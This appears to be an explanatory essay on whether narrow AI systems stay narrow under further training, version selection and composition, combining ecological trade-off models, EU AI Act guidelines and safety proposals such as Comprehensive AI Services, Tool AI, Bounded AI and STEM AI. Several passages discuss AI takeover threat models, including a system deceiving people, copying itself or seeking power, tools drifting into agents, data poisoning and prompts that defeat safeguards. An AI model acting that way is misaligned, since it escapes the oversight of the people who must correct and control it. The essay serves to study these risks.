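# Whether narrowly specialized AI systems stay narrow under continued optimization

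## What it means for a system to be narrow and to be optimized further

A narrow AI system, such as one that plays chess, transcribes speech or forecasts the weather, performs well on one family of tasks and poorly on most others. Several proposals for safer AI rely on narrow systems that are very capable in their domain. But developers usually train a working system further, replace it with improved versions and build it into larger products. Whether it stays narrow after these changes is an open question, and two well-known kinds of system suggest opposite answers.

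Programmers have been improving chess engines since the 1950s. Stockfish, a free program and one of the strongest engines, beats any human even on old hardware and is still improving. Version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 on Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess, and version 19 gained up to 44 more. (A 46-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 57 per cent.) Version 18 also improved at Fischer Random Chess, which shuffles the starting position and is about the furthest variant from ordinary chess that the program plays.

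A language model also starts from a single task, predicting the next fragment of a text, but it shows that a narrow training objective need not produce a narrow system. The texts include computer programs, recipes and medical advice, so a network that gets better at prediction gets better at writing code as well. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the best models at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. They claim that the most competent system in any domain today is a general one, though chess at least is an exception.

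### Training and evolution in brief

Both cases involve a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent is the usual way to set them. A computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error (the "loss"), works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all the changes at once and repeats. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its slope with respect to each weight and η the step size. The loss counts only the examples in the training data. Nothing in the rule protects or removes an ability that those examples do not exercise.

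Pretraining is the first long run of this procedure, on a very large and usually varied body of data. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller and usually narrower set, such as medical questions with reference answers. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This requires a way to score attempts, but nobody has to supply the right answer.

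Living specialists arise differently, through mutation and natural selection. A mutation is a heritable change in an organism's genetic material that arises regardless of whether it will help. Fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring that an organism of a given type can expect in a given environment. Through natural selection, types with higher fitness become more common because they leave more descendants. A specialist is an organism that does well in only a few environments, while a generalist does acceptably in many. Both terms also apply to AI systems, with tasks in place of environments.

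### Capability profiles and breadth

A capability profile is a set of scores over a list of tasks or abilities. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) define one fairly exactly in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They select four of fourteen cognitive abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; forming concepts and learning from examples; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A language model uses a scoring guide to rate how heavily each test question draws on each ability. An AI model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time.

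Breadth is the number of different tasks a system can handle at a useful level, so it depends on what level counts as useful. For organisms, the natural threshold is survival. Holt's *Evolution of the Ecological Niche* (2014) defines a species' niche as the range of environments within which it persists and outside of which it goes extinct. AI systems have no such obvious threshold. Of the fifteen language models for which Burden and colleagues publish average scores, eight clear a threshold of 3.5, four clear 4.0 and only one clears 4.5.

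Averaging the scores can also hide how narrow a system is. An imaginary specialist with scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 has an ordinary average of 2, the same as a weak generalist that scores 2 on everything. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is 1.25 for the specialist and still 2 for the generalist. The choice of average hardly matters for the fifteen language models, because each model's scores are fairly even. That is some evidence that language models are broad, but the choice would matter a good deal if the sample included chess engines or weather models.

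### Levins' measure

Ecologists met these problems earlier. The most widely used index of niche breadth comes from Levins (1968), in *Evolution in Changing Environments*. Suppose that a fraction p₁ of a species' individuals use one resource, p₂ another, and so on. Then

B = 1 / Σp²

where the sum runs over all the resources. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 the sum of squares is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and B is about 1.22. With equal shares the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and B is 2. In general B runs from 1, when every individual uses the same resource, up to the number of resources on the list, when use is perfectly even. It reads as an effective number of resources: the first species uses two, strictly speaking, but lives almost as if there were one.

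The result depends on who drew up the list. Colwell and Futuyma (1971), in *On the Measurement of Niche Breadth and Overlap*, recall a familiar sophistry that calls the koala a generalist because it eats many sorts of eucalyptus leaf, and the opossum a specialist because it eats garbage. They also imagine an ecologist using ten plots to count five species of soil mite that live between a stream bank and a dry hillside. For the same mites, one spacing of the plots makes the species at the two ends of the moisture range look broader than those in the middle, and another spacing makes them look narrower.

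Test suites for AI have the same weakness. A chess engine used equally for openings, endgames, puzzles and Fischer Random has a breadth of 4 if those count as four tasks, but only 1 if they count as one. Colwell and Futuyma propose weighting each resource by how distinct it is, measured by how much the mix of other species living on it differs from the mix elsewhere. An AI counterpart might treat two tasks as distinct to the extent that other systems' scores on one fail to predict their scores on the other. Chess openings and endgames would then count as nearly one task.

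Shares of use also don't measure skill. If a company deploys a language model as a coding assistant, 95 per cent of its work may be code and 5 per cent everything else. B is then about 1.1, yet the model can still discuss Roman history. Replacing use with scores doesn't fix the formula, because shares must add up to one, so improving one skill shrinks the shares of the others. A system that scores 50 on chess and 10 on arithmetic has a B of about 1.38. If its chess score rises to 90 and its arithmetic score stays the same, B drops to 1.22, which indicates narrowing even though the system has lost nothing. For questions about safety, the plain count against a fixed bar is the better guide, and Levins' measure is most useful for describing what people do with a system.

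### Latent breadth

A profile records what a system does now. Latent breadth covers the abilities it does not show now but would gain with little further training. A test runs the system with its weights fixed, so it cannot show how close those weights are to ones that would pass. Two networks may both score zero on a programming test even though one could learn to program with an afternoon of fine-tuning and the other would have to learn from scratch.

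Michaud and colleagues trained toy networks on two separate groups of artificial puzzles, then deleted as many of the neurons that mattered least to the first group as they could without ruining performance on it. In many of the networks, a small amount of extra training then restored part of the ability on the second group. The amount restored varied between training runs, and in some networks the deletion removed that ability permanently. The experiment shows that a test can miss latent breadth, but because the networks were toys, it doesn't show how often this happens in large systems.

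High skill at one task does not show whether a system is narrow, either. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills. People have to learn chess using abilities that also serve for other tasks, so it is reasonable to infer general intelligence from a person's strong play. The inference fails for a machine because its designers can reach almost any level of skill at one task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Stockfish's rating is therefore not evidence that it has latent breadth, or that some other strong specialist lacks it.

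An evaluator could measure latent breadth directly by fixing a training budget, fine-tuning the system on each of many new tasks, and counting the tasks on which it reaches the useful level. This requires many training runs and covers only the tasks somebody thought to try. It would be better to know in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique that sets such a bound and doubt that one will appear soon.

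Poor testing can also hide abilities. A better-worded prompt sometimes brings out a skill without any change to the weights. That skill was already part of the system's breadth, which the earlier test underestimated.

### Three levels of optimization

Optimization pressure is any repeated process that keeps whatever scores better. It can act on an AI system at three levels, and a system can stay narrow at one level while broadening at another.

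The lowest level of optimization is further training of the same weights. All of a network's abilities depend on these weights, so a change that improves the trained task may improve or harm others. An effect on tasks outside the training data is called transfer, or negative transfer if performance gets worse. The loss of an earlier ability during new training is also called forgetting.

Another kind of optimization is selection among successive versions, in which developers build variants, compare them and keep the winner, which may share no weights with its predecessor. The chess engine Stockfish has changed a great deal in this way. Version 16.1 dropped the handcrafted rules it had used to judge positions and relied entirely on neural networks, while the task stayed the same. But developers pick the winner only by its score, so a broader system can win. Michaud and colleagues note that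 developers who want a model for one domain now typically fine-tune a general one instead of training a specialist from scratch. A firm that replaces its old specialist with such a model has a broader product than before, although no individual network became broader.

The third level is assembling several models and ordinary programs into a composite system. Burden and colleagues point out that a web search lets a model use information it never learned, and that a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic. A chess engine and a language model connected together can play at full strength and explain the moves, though the engine itself remains as narrow as before. A general model can also sit inside a device that passes it only one kind of request. The product is then narrow only while that restriction remains, because the model's weights are still general.

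The obvious way to detect broadening at any of these levels is to compare a system's profiles before and after a change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. This works well for their purpose, deciding when a modified model counts as a new one, because successive changes in the same direction accumulate. It is less suited to tracking breadth. The sum is 2 both when a specialist's scores go from 4, 1, 1 and 1 to 6, 1, 1 and 1, which deepens its specialty, and when they go to 4, 2, 2 and 1, which begins to broaden it.

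### Where European law draws the line

The European Union has had to turn these ideas into a rule, because its AI Act puts duties on companies that offer "general-purpose" AI models. The Act's definition asks for "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", without a test for either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model presumptively counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions in both directions, as its own examples illustrate:

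| Model trained for | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of internet text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Text, without competence across many tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if competent only at that |
| Composing music from text prompts | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if competent only at that |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
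| Modelling weather | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The transcription model meets the criterion for both compute and output type, but the Commission still treats it as narrow if transcription is all it does well. Compute and output type therefore work as a first filter, and the decision depends on a judgement of breadth, for which the guidelines set no numerical threshold.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP and later raised it to 10²³, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The Commission said it raised the threshold because the smaller models among its reference examples were non-commercial research projects, which it did not think the Act should cover. That explanation concerns whom to regulate and has no bearing on the point at which a model becomes general. The threshold was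 still 10²³ at the end of July 2026, according to another law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, but it bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission treats a general-purpose model as beginning with its large pretraining run and counts any later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Different rules apply when another company modifies it. A model can therefore remain the same model legally even as its capabilities change. The exemption for narrow models, on a plain reading, depends on what a model can competently do as it stands, so a transcription model with broad latent capabilities could qualify until fine-tuning brings them out.

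## Safety proposals that rely on narrow systems

Several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on some part of it staying narrow. They mostly address the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which would do it far better than any person. Such a system might have harmful goals that nobody noticed during training, but it could do much less damage if it lacked the skills to deceive people, copy itself to other computers or plan a seizure of power. Narrowness therefore offers some protection even when developers can't be sure what a system's goals are.

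The proposals differ in where they place the limit that keeps a system narrow, which affects whether the limit would still hold if the system were trained further, replaced by a newer version or built into a larger product.

### Many services in place of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the most detailed of these proposals, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Developers would build a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or checking a design. Developing a new service is also a set of tasks, so AI would gradually take over that work too. The collection could eventually do anything people might want from a superintelligent agent, including improving AI, without needing any component that pursues its own aims in the world.

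Part of the safety would come from what each service lacks. A system cannot output information it never received, in training or in use, unless it can infer that information, and inference has limits. For example, someone who knew physics but no language could not work out a Wikipedia article. A service should also lack skills far from its task. Drexler expected, for instance, that a translation system would be unable to guide a vehicle. The rest would come from how people combine services. One service can propose a plan and a competing service can criticize it. If each is a fixed function, which returns an output for an input and does not adapt, the two cannot negotiate a deal.

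Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) depends on its services staying narrow through further training and selection among versions. Drexler expects both processes to help keep them narrow. Developers pay more to train and run larger models, so the harder they optimize a service for a bounded task, the less capacity it should have for anything else. This argument works if each service has to be worth its own cost and if knowledge from outside the task doesn't improve performance on it. The second condition fails in one of Drexler's own examples, translation, which he says broad knowledge of the world can improve. He answers that a service can have broad knowledge and still perform a bounded task.

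Language models have also weakened the first condition, because one expensive training run can now support many uses. After OpenAI released GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, whereas a single general technology now translates, summarizes, answers medical questions and writes code. He thinks his broader picture has held up, because developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, and the adapted models are often cheaper and more reliable. But their narrowness then comes from the assigned job rather than the weights, and a new prompt may be enough to change the job. Drexler also conceded that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them.

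### Limits on combinations of abilities

*Engineering the future* (2025), a chapter of Keep The Future Human by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is more permissive. Aguirre's "Tool AI" covers any system that does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (meaning capability). If each property is either high or low, there are eight combinations, and the proposal forbids one. Aguirre puts systems high on only one property among the least problematic, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and the Go program AlphaGo (intelligence). Systems high on two have more uses, but they are riskier and take major effort to manage.

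Whether a system has to be narrow depends on its other properties. A highly capable system that acts on its own must stay narrow through further training and version selection, because becoming general would give it the forbidden combination of high capability, autonomy and generality. The safety of a capable, general system that only answers questions depends instead on people making the decisions.

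Aguirre admits in a footnote that pushing very hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others. Driving, for example, is nominally one task, and relatively small AI systems can do it fairly reliably, but Aguirre observes that making them reliable enough to be safe requires extensive knowledge of the world. A developer who only wants fewer crashes may therefore end up with a broader system. Aguirre suggests in another footnote that developers with a fixed computing budget might spend half of it on general pretraining and half on a narrower range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman in that range and near human level elsewhere. The Tool AI proposal would permit such a system if it lacked autonomy, even though it would not be narrow.

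*Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes limits on particular abilities. It describes a space with one dimension for each ability an AI system might have. Combinations of abilities above a lower boundary would deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence. Combinations above an upper boundary would let a system cause catastrophic harm that nobody could interrupt. Bounded AI systems would sit between the two boundaries, in a "Goldilocks zone", and would be strong in some abilities and weak in others.

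One of the post's examples is an assistant that looks for new drugs and tests them in laboratory glassware or on organoids, small lab-grown models of organs. It must be able to understand the research literature, use search tools, use what it finds to guide a search through possible molecules, and design and run experiments. It must not be good at modelling or persuading people, or have the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere. A trusted person or a conventional program would also check every experiment before the assistant ran it.

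Mateusz applies these limits to the whole system, because adding tools to a model can give it abilities it lacked alone, while monitoring can take some away. The limits therefore have to hold at all three levels of optimization, which makes Bounded AI the most demanding of the proposals. Mateusz treats it as an open question whether the zone exists at all, and whether a system that starts comfortably inside it might leave as it learns, as people modify it or as its surroundings change.

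The evidence that developers can keep a system narrow is fairly thin. The post points out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o1 model could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses. Such gaps show that a system can have one ability and lack another, but not that a developer can choose which abilities it lacks, and the post expresses uncertainty about how long the gaps will last. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better example because it is very useful to biologists and nobody had to remove dangerous abilities from it afterwards.

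### An AI that knows nothing about people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools to examine the model's internal workings and check that it was not reasoning about anything else.

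Such a model might fold proteins, prove theorems and design nanotechnology, so it need not be narrow in the usual sense of doing few tasks. Its important limitation is that it has no model of human beings. Hubinger argues that this would make it much less able to trick people. It might also make the model less likely to become an agent, if learning to represent agents makes a network more prone to act like one.

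The gap has to survive further training, and clean training data alone would not guarantee that. Hubinger points out that a model that considers only permitted subjects could still create other models that consider forbidden ones. For example, a model limited to engineering could design a learning algorithm, which could then learn about people. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or limiting any such search to the immediate task. It is unclear which approach is right.

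Another drawback of STEM AI is that it cannot help with alignment research, the study of how to give AI systems the goals people intend, because that research requires thinking about people. Hubinger warns that STEM AI could produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Bounded AI has a similar limitation. Mateusz excludes automated alignment research from it, arguing that people understand the field too poorly to set reliable bounds. Anyone who used either approach and still meant to build general AI later would need other help making it safe.

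Hubinger's survey includes another way to confine a system, called narrow reward modelling. Developers train an agent on one kind of problem, alongside a second model that learns from human feedback what counts as good behaviour. They also train the agent to halt whenever it meets a situation too unlike its training. This restricts what the agent does, but the agent may still have the skills to act in those situations, and further training could make it less likely to halt.

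### Narrowness as the user sees it

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialization in companies as well as software. It calls a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. By this definition, a firm that delivers one product is specialized, even though it also does accounting, sales and personnel management internally. A program that only recommends videos is also specialized, even if it has trillions of parameters.

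The main reasons for relying on narrow systems come from security. Engineers can study and test a component thoroughly if it does one thing. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, has had decades of scrutiny for this reason, and much modern software relies on it. Engineers can also give a specialized component only the access it needs. A model that classifies images doesn't need the internet or the user's files, so an attacker who takes it over doesn't get access to them.

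Other reasons concern the model itself. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that more parameters give attackers more room to plant harmful training examples that don't stand out, and that longer inputs give them more room for prompts that defeat safeguards. Data from many sources are also harder to clean. These reasons favor smaller models and more uniform data, whereas the argument about access applies equally to a very large general network behind a restricted interface. The proposal therefore mainly requires finished products to stay narrow, but some of its benefits also depend on how the model is trained.

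Any count of the tasks open to users depends on who lists them. A language model may offer only one function, continuing a text, so it looks highly specialized if one counts functions. But its users can still put almost any task into words, so it looks highly general if one counts requests. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not claim to have a rigorous definition.

They also take up a statistical argument against specialization, known as Stein's paradox. Suppose someone measures k unrelated quantities once each, with random errors of variance 1. Taking each measurement at face value gives a total expected squared error of k. If k is at least 3, multiplying every measurement by

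1 − (k − 2) / Σx²

where the sum runs over the squared measurements, gives a lower total whatever the true values are. With ten quantities whose true values are all zero, the total falls from 10 to 2. When the true values are far from zero, the saving almost disappears. Learning about unrelated things together can therefore beat learning about each separately.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that Stein's paradox ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Its guarantee also covers only the total error, so the error on any one quantity can rise. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer who cares about only one task will benefit from adding others.

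### What a treaty against superintelligence would exempt

Narrow systems also matter to proposals that would stop the development of general ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement would still allow safe narrow models, with explicit exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, and they accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

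The full draft of the agreement (2025) exempts narrow applications more fully in research than in training. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, so long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. Narrow models get no automatic exemption from the training limits, which ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. A technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, but the United States and China could each veto them.

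A speech-transcription model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors unless it was exempt, even though the European Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if it did only transcription well. Many strong specialized models would fall below both compute limits. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

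The drafters would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Exemptions have the same problem, because the technical body would have to judge in advance whether a very large medical model will stay narrow. The draft partly addresses this by letting the body inspect copies of a model during training and order a pause if worrying abilities appear. It also bans runs above 10²³ FLOP that further train existing models, which would limit how far anyone could broaden an old one.

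### When the parts are narrow and the whole is general

Drexler and Aguirre both accept composite systems that are general as a whole. Drexler says that combined services could reproduce any behaviour of a single general agent. Aguirre would allow assemblies of AI models and ordinary programs in which no component is close to AGI and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. Under these proposals, confinement therefore cannot mean that the whole system is unable to do most things.

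Safety in a system built from narrow AI services has to mean that people control the services and what passes between them. Drexler gives the example of a system that organizes food production. Its calls to services that prepare and deliver food would be normal, but a call to a service that makes nerve poisons could set off a warning, even if nobody understood the networks involved. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions and wants guarantees wherever a system acts alone. For him, a guarantee is a probability of failure together with a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, such as a proof that a person can always shut the system down.

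A bank uses a similar method when it requires several employees to complete a large payment. This guards against one dishonest employee, but not against misconduct by the bank itself. Likewise, dividing a general system into narrow services makes it harder for a faulty part to do great harm, but the people who run the whole system can still misuse it. Drexler lists the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of CAIS.

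The coordinator is another weak point, because interpreting requests and passing work to the right services takes broad understanding. Drexler accepts this in later comments, where he expects the most versatile services to interpret what people want and to coordinate other models. At least one part of the composite would then be broad. CAIS could also develop any service it lacked, so the potential breadth of the whole system would be very large even if every existing service were narrow.

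### One general learner in place of many services

A more basic objection to CAIS is that a single general learning algorithm may make separate services unnecessary. If one network can learn to program, negotiate and plan, it can combine these skills without engineers connecting three systems. Michaud and colleagues claim that the most competent system in almost any field is now a general one, which would support this objection.

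Drexler originally replied that people value AI for the tasks it does, and that no single task requires every skill. He argued that any technology good enough to build a general agent could also build services, which developers could test, replace and use to check one another. He also distinguished learning from competence, since a general learner can stay in the laboratory and produce systems that do one job and stop learning once deployed. He has since accepted that language models significantly, but not decisively, weaken his argument that general agents would be harder to build.

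Another reply draws on the economic theory of comparative advantage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a less capable worker is still useful to a more capable one if each concentrates on the work where its relative advantage is greatest. If a general model is ten times as good as a specialist at research but only twice as good at transcription, and its computing time is scarce, its owner gains by leaving transcription to the specialist. Narrow systems can therefore remain useful even when general ones are better at everything. However, this does not stop anyone from building general systems, and the argument weakens as computing time becomes cheaper.

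The objection weakens CAIS more as a forecast than as a design. Developers could still build AI as a set of bounded services, but they have less reason to when selling access to the general model is simpler.

### Why tools might become agents

The idea of a tool AI is older than Aguirre's version. As Mateusz recounts, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that an advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, while an agent also carries out the action.

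The essayist Gwern Branwen replied, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition would push tools toward agency, because a system that doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step is faster and more profitable. Gwern also argued that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Mateusz adds that developers could exploit vague wording in a rule against agents while technically complying with it. A sufficiently capable system with a goal might also have its own reasons to become more like an agent.

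Agency is different from breadth. A chess engine that plays online without supervision is an agent, but it is no broader than one that only suggests moves. Gwern's argument is therefore most serious for systems that are already general and capable, and that stay within Aguirre's limits only because they lack autonomy. It affects narrow systems less directly. Turning one into an agent can broaden it, because carrying out a whole job usually takes more skills than giving advice about it. A program that ranks molecules needs chemistry, while one that runs the laboratory must also order supplies and cope with broken equipment.

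Mateusz proposes allowing agents but confining them to narrow domains, so that users still get much of the benefit of autonomy. Mateusz claims this would reduce the problem but not remove it. Drexler also allows agents as services, and argues that a goal with limited time and resources gives a system little reason to seek power. Aguirre relies more on law, and expects limits on computation to make modular systems the practical choice. Under all three proposals, users still have a reason to widen an agent's domain once it works well.

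### Dangerous skills inside the useful domain

Even a perfectly narrow system can be dangerous if its specialty includes a harmful skill. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and considers such domains common. The examples include self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy.

The drug-research assistant's forbidden abilities, persuasion and self-copying, lie outside chemistry. But a program that can search for molecules with a chosen effect on the body can in principle search for harmful molecules too, and without that ability the assistant couldn't do its job. The post's software-writing agent has a similar problem. It must write and test secure programs but must not be able to insert weaknesses deliberately, and both tasks require much of the same knowledge.

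Some skills outside the assistant's specialty are also hard to exclude. The assistant has to read papers, and developers usually teach networks to read well by training them on varied text, much of it about people. Mateusz replies that training for drug research need not include politics or society. The post also mentions, not very seriously, a plan to train a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker model would translate only its medical results into English, so the scientific AI would have trouble manipulating anyone directly.

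The more practical replies depend on supervision. Besides the checks on each experiment, the post suggests extensive tests or formal proofs for software. Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models, since people who can modify a model can usually remove its safeguards. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would restrict each component's access, but they warn that this fails if other programs or people act on its output without checking it. For example, a language model that automatically answers email can spread a malicious message from one inbox to the next. These measures may well work, but a general system would need them too, so narrowness adds little protection against harms within the domain.

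### What each proposal assumes

| Proposal | What must stay narrow | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | The task and resources of each service; the whole may be general | One general model replaces the services, or coordinates them without effective checks |
| Tool AI | Any system that is already highly capable and autonomous | Improving one of the three properties also raises the others |
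| Bounded AI | The abilities of the complete system, including its tools | Useful work requires a forbidden ability, or a later change adds one |
| Science-only AI | The subject matter, which must exclude people | The model learns about people indirectly, or builds another model that does |
| Specialized non-human entities | The range of tasks open to outside users | A single function, such as continuing a text, accepts almost any task |
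| Treaty exemptions for narrow models | Any large model that regulators exempt | The model gains general abilities that regulators did not foresee |

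## When skill at one task costs skill at another

Some of these proposals, most openly Drexler's, assume that breadth has drawbacks. Ecologists have long used the same idea to explain why specialists exist. A generalist can live in more places and eat more things, so if generality had no drawbacks, generalists should have displaced specialists.

### Levins' fitness set

Levins, whose index of niche breadth appeared earlier, also built the standard model of this cost. Take two tasks and give every possible design a score on each, x on one and y on the other. Each design is then a point on a graph, and Levins called the collection of all attainable points the fitness set. Along its outer edge, the frontier, lie the designs that cannot improve on one task without getting worse on the other. The environment decides how much each task counts. If an organism meets the x task a fraction p of the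 time, its average score is

px + (1 − p)y

and selection favours whichever attainable design has the highest average.

A convenient family of frontiers is

xᵃ + yᵃ = 1

where a sets the curvature. A pure specialist scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the other, so with equal weights it averages 0.5 whatever the curvature. A generalist that treats both tasks alike scores 2^(−1/a) on each. If a is 2, the frontier is a quarter-circle that bulges outward, and the generalist averages 0.71 and wins. If a is 0.5, the frontier sags inward, the generalist averages only 0.25 and the specialist wins easily. If a is 1, the frontier is a straight line and every design on it ties.

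A trade-off between tasks produces specialists only if it is so steep that a generalist is less than half as good at each task as that task's specialist. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) reports the same threshold in models of parasites that can infect two kinds of host.

The weights also matter. Suppose the frontier is the quarter-circle and the environment gives the two tasks weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The best design has y/x = 0.1/0.9, with skill of about 0.99 on the main task and 0.11 on the minor one. Its weighted average is 0.906, against 0.900 for the pure specialist. This very small advantage exists because the curve is steep at the specialist's end, where lowering skill on the main task from 1 to 0.99 raises skill on the minor one from 0 to 0.14. More generally, for any a above 1, the best design has y/x = ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(a − 1)), so the skill it keeps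 on a minor task depends heavily on the curvature.

| a | Shape of frontier | Generalist's score on each task | Best design's score on a minor task with weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Sags inward | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | Straight | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Bulges slightly | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Quarter-circle | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Bulges strongly | 0.79 | 0.33 |

An inward frontier would keep a specialist narrow under continued optimization. With a = 0.5 and equal weights, a specialist that takes a small step towards the other task might move from scores of 1 and 0 to 0.81 and 0.01, for example, which lowers its average from 0.5 to 0.41. Natural selection and gradient descent both work by small improvements, so they would undo the step. On an outward frontier, the same processes push a pure specialist towards some breadth whenever the other task has any weight.

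All of this assumes that a good score on one task can make up for a bad score on the other, which isn't always true. If the environment changes from one generation to the next, fitness multiplies across generations, and the quantity to maximize becomes xᵖy^(1 − p). A specialist that scores 0 in one environment then scores 0 overall, and the generalist wins even on the inward frontier. A software company that releases a model only if it passes all of several tests is using a rule closer to this one than to an average.

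### Designs below the frontier

Until a system reaches the frontier, it can improve at both skills at once. With the quarter-circle, a system that scores 0.6 and 0.2 is inside the frontier, and so is one that scores 0.9 and 0.4. An engineer could go from the first to the second, improving the specialty by half and doubling the minor skill, without any trade-off.

The frontier can also move. If a system's capacity doubles and the curve becomes x² + y² = 4, the best design for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 0.22 on the minor task instead of 0.11. If breadth is the plain count of tasks scoring above a fixed useful level of 0.2, the smaller system has a breadth of 1 and the larger a breadth of 2, even though the tasks compete in the same way and the environment rewards the minor one no more than before. A trade-off that exists at every size may therefore not keep a growing system narrow.

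### How often biologists find the trade-off

Levins assumed a trade-off and asked what would follow. Measurements of whether organisms actually face one have long been mixed. When Futuyma and Moreno published their review, *The Evolution of Ecological Specialization*, in 1988, trade-offs were a leading explanation for specialists. Biologists then tried to measure them directly. Visher and Boots summarize the results: trade-offs appear in some experimental and natural systems but are "far from universally observed". In viruses, the correlation between fitness on one host and fitness on another can be negative, zero or positive.

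Some experiments may miss trade-offs because of how they test for them. Laboratories usually give organisms plenty of food, which can hide a loss that would matter in the wild, and the loss may be in a trait that nobody measured. The organisms may also be below the frontier. Visher and Boots describe a yeast study that found a clear frontier between metabolic functions, but also many genotypes well short of it. Those genotypes could improve at one function for a while without getting worse at another, and would face the trade-off later. In an *E. coli* experiment, populations adapting to several food sources at first kept pace with populations adapting to one, and only later fell behind. A meta-analysis that Visher and Boots discuss also found trade-offs more often in longer experiments. We would expect this if organisms start below a frontier and slowly approach it, though unused abilities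 can also decay over long periods without any trade-off.

Whether specialization involves a trade-off can vary even within one species and one laboratory. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach…*, grew 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations, under various doses of salt or copper. Yeast that adapted to heavy salt became less fit without salt, and yeast that adapted to salt-free conditions became less fit in heavy salt. Copper produced little sign of a trade-off. Without added copper, yeast that had adapted to heavy copper did about as well as its ancestors, and yeast that had evolved without added copper often became better at tolerating it. A few lineages that had evolved under alternating conditions even outperformed specialists in the specialists' own environment,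 so those specialists had not yet reached the frontier.

Biology gives good reason to look for trade-offs between tasks in AI systems, and to look again after long optimization, but it doesn't justify assuming that any particular pair of tasks has one.

### The argument that specialization wins

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that AI will and should specialize. They start by claiming that even people are specialists. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can beat him. They argue that evolution equipped humans for a small range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we fail to notice the tasks outside that range.

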